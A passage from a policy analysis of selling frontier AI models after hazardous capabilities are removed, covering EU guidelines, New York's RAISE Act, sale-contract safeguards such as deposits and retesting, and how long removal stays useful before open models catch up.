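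The Commission set a high computation threshold so that companies could adapt models without much paperwork. That aim is reasonable, but the threshold makes the rule almost useless for detecting a restored capability. The rule's underlying principle is more suitable. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of computation used only creates a presumption that it does. Restoring a model's ability to help with biological weapons would surely be a significant change. A rule for handovers should use test scores as its trigger rather than computation.

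The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may also have changed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) refers to guidelines on the same subject published on 18 July 2026, though the year may be a typo for 2025. Anyone planning a sale should check the current text.

### What New York's law requires after a transfer

New York's RAISE Act is unusual in mentioning transfers of ownership. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

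Under the original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a buyer that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a leading model took over the duties of a large developer. Those duties included keeping a safety protocol and not deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text also covered models distilled from leading ones if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million.

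The revised version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But it dropped the clause on buyers, the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk, and the separate coverage of distilled models. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that only buys such a model doesn't clearly qualify. A buyer that fine-tunes the model might, because the Act counts fine-tuning together with the original training run, but the wording is ambiguous.

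The revised Act mentions a change of owner only in its rules on disclosure statements. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, must file a statement with the state and renew it whenever ownership of a model is transferred. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not what the model can do or what the seller removed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of such a company's revenue.

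Other parts of the Act may be more useful. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before it deploys a substantially modified version of a model. "Deploy" includes making the model available to a third party for use or copying, so handing over a reduced model would probably require such a summary. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a seller from exaggerating how much of the capability it had removed. A buyer that is also a large developer would have to report on any substantially modified version it deployed, and regularly send summaries of the risks from its internal use to the state.

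None of this applies to a government successor, because the Act defines a person as nongovernmental and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### What a sale contract can add

Because the law leaves large gaps, the sale contract has to provide most of the safeguards. It should forbid the buyer to restore the listed capabilities by any of the four routes, require it to report any surviving copy it finds, and give a named evaluator the right to retest the model. If a capability returns by accident, a sensible contract would give the buyer a few days to withdraw the affected version without penalty, because otherwise the buyer would have a reason to hide the problem.

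A contract normally binds only the people who sign it, so it should require the buyer to impose the same terms on anyone it sells to. The seller may also cease to exist, especially in an insolvency, so the right to enforce the terms should belong to somebody who will still exist, such as the evaluator or a public body.

A deposit held by a third party would be a better deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit after the weights have spread. The buyer would get the money back after a fixed period of successful retests. To discourage a purely commercial buyer, the deposit has to satisfy:

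deposit × chance of detection > gain from restoring the capability

If the chance of detection is 28%, the deposit must be more than about three and a half times the gain. A deposit that size might deter a security company that would earn a little more from a better hacking tool. No deposit would deter a buyer that wanted a biological weapon, and the holder shouldn't sell to such a buyer.

### How much time a removal buys

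Removing a capability, even perfectly, loses much of its value when anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of six to twelve months.

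The gap starts when the parent model first reaches the frontier, not when the holder removes the capability. A rough estimate is therefore:

time bought = lag of open models − age of the parent model at the transfer

Suppose a company releases a leading model on 1 January and immediately begins a 90-day sale. When the buyer receives the reduced model at the start of April, open models will be about a month from matching the parent's overall ability and one to four months from matching its cyber ability. If the sale begins two months later, open models will have caught up overall by the handover, and at most about two months of the cyber lead will remain.

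These figures could be too pessimistic. An open model might match the parent on benchmarks but be worse at long, practical tasks. Neither recent estimate is specific to biology, where the gap could be wider if some open developers filter their training data. Open developers could also stop releasing their best models as the dangers grow. But the lag is an average, so one unusually capable release could end the advantage early.

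A few months can still be useful. If the parent model is good at finding software flaws, for example, defenders can use that time to fix some of them. Baker and colleagues expect computing to become too cheap for inspectors to hold back any particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to prepare defences before a new capability spreads.

The lag also suggests when the checks can end. At each retest, the evaluator could run the same hazardous-capability tests on the best open models, with their safeguards off and with the same tools. Once one of them does as well as the parent did, further inspections of the successor would add very little. Until then, the evaluator should keep retesting, even if that takes years.
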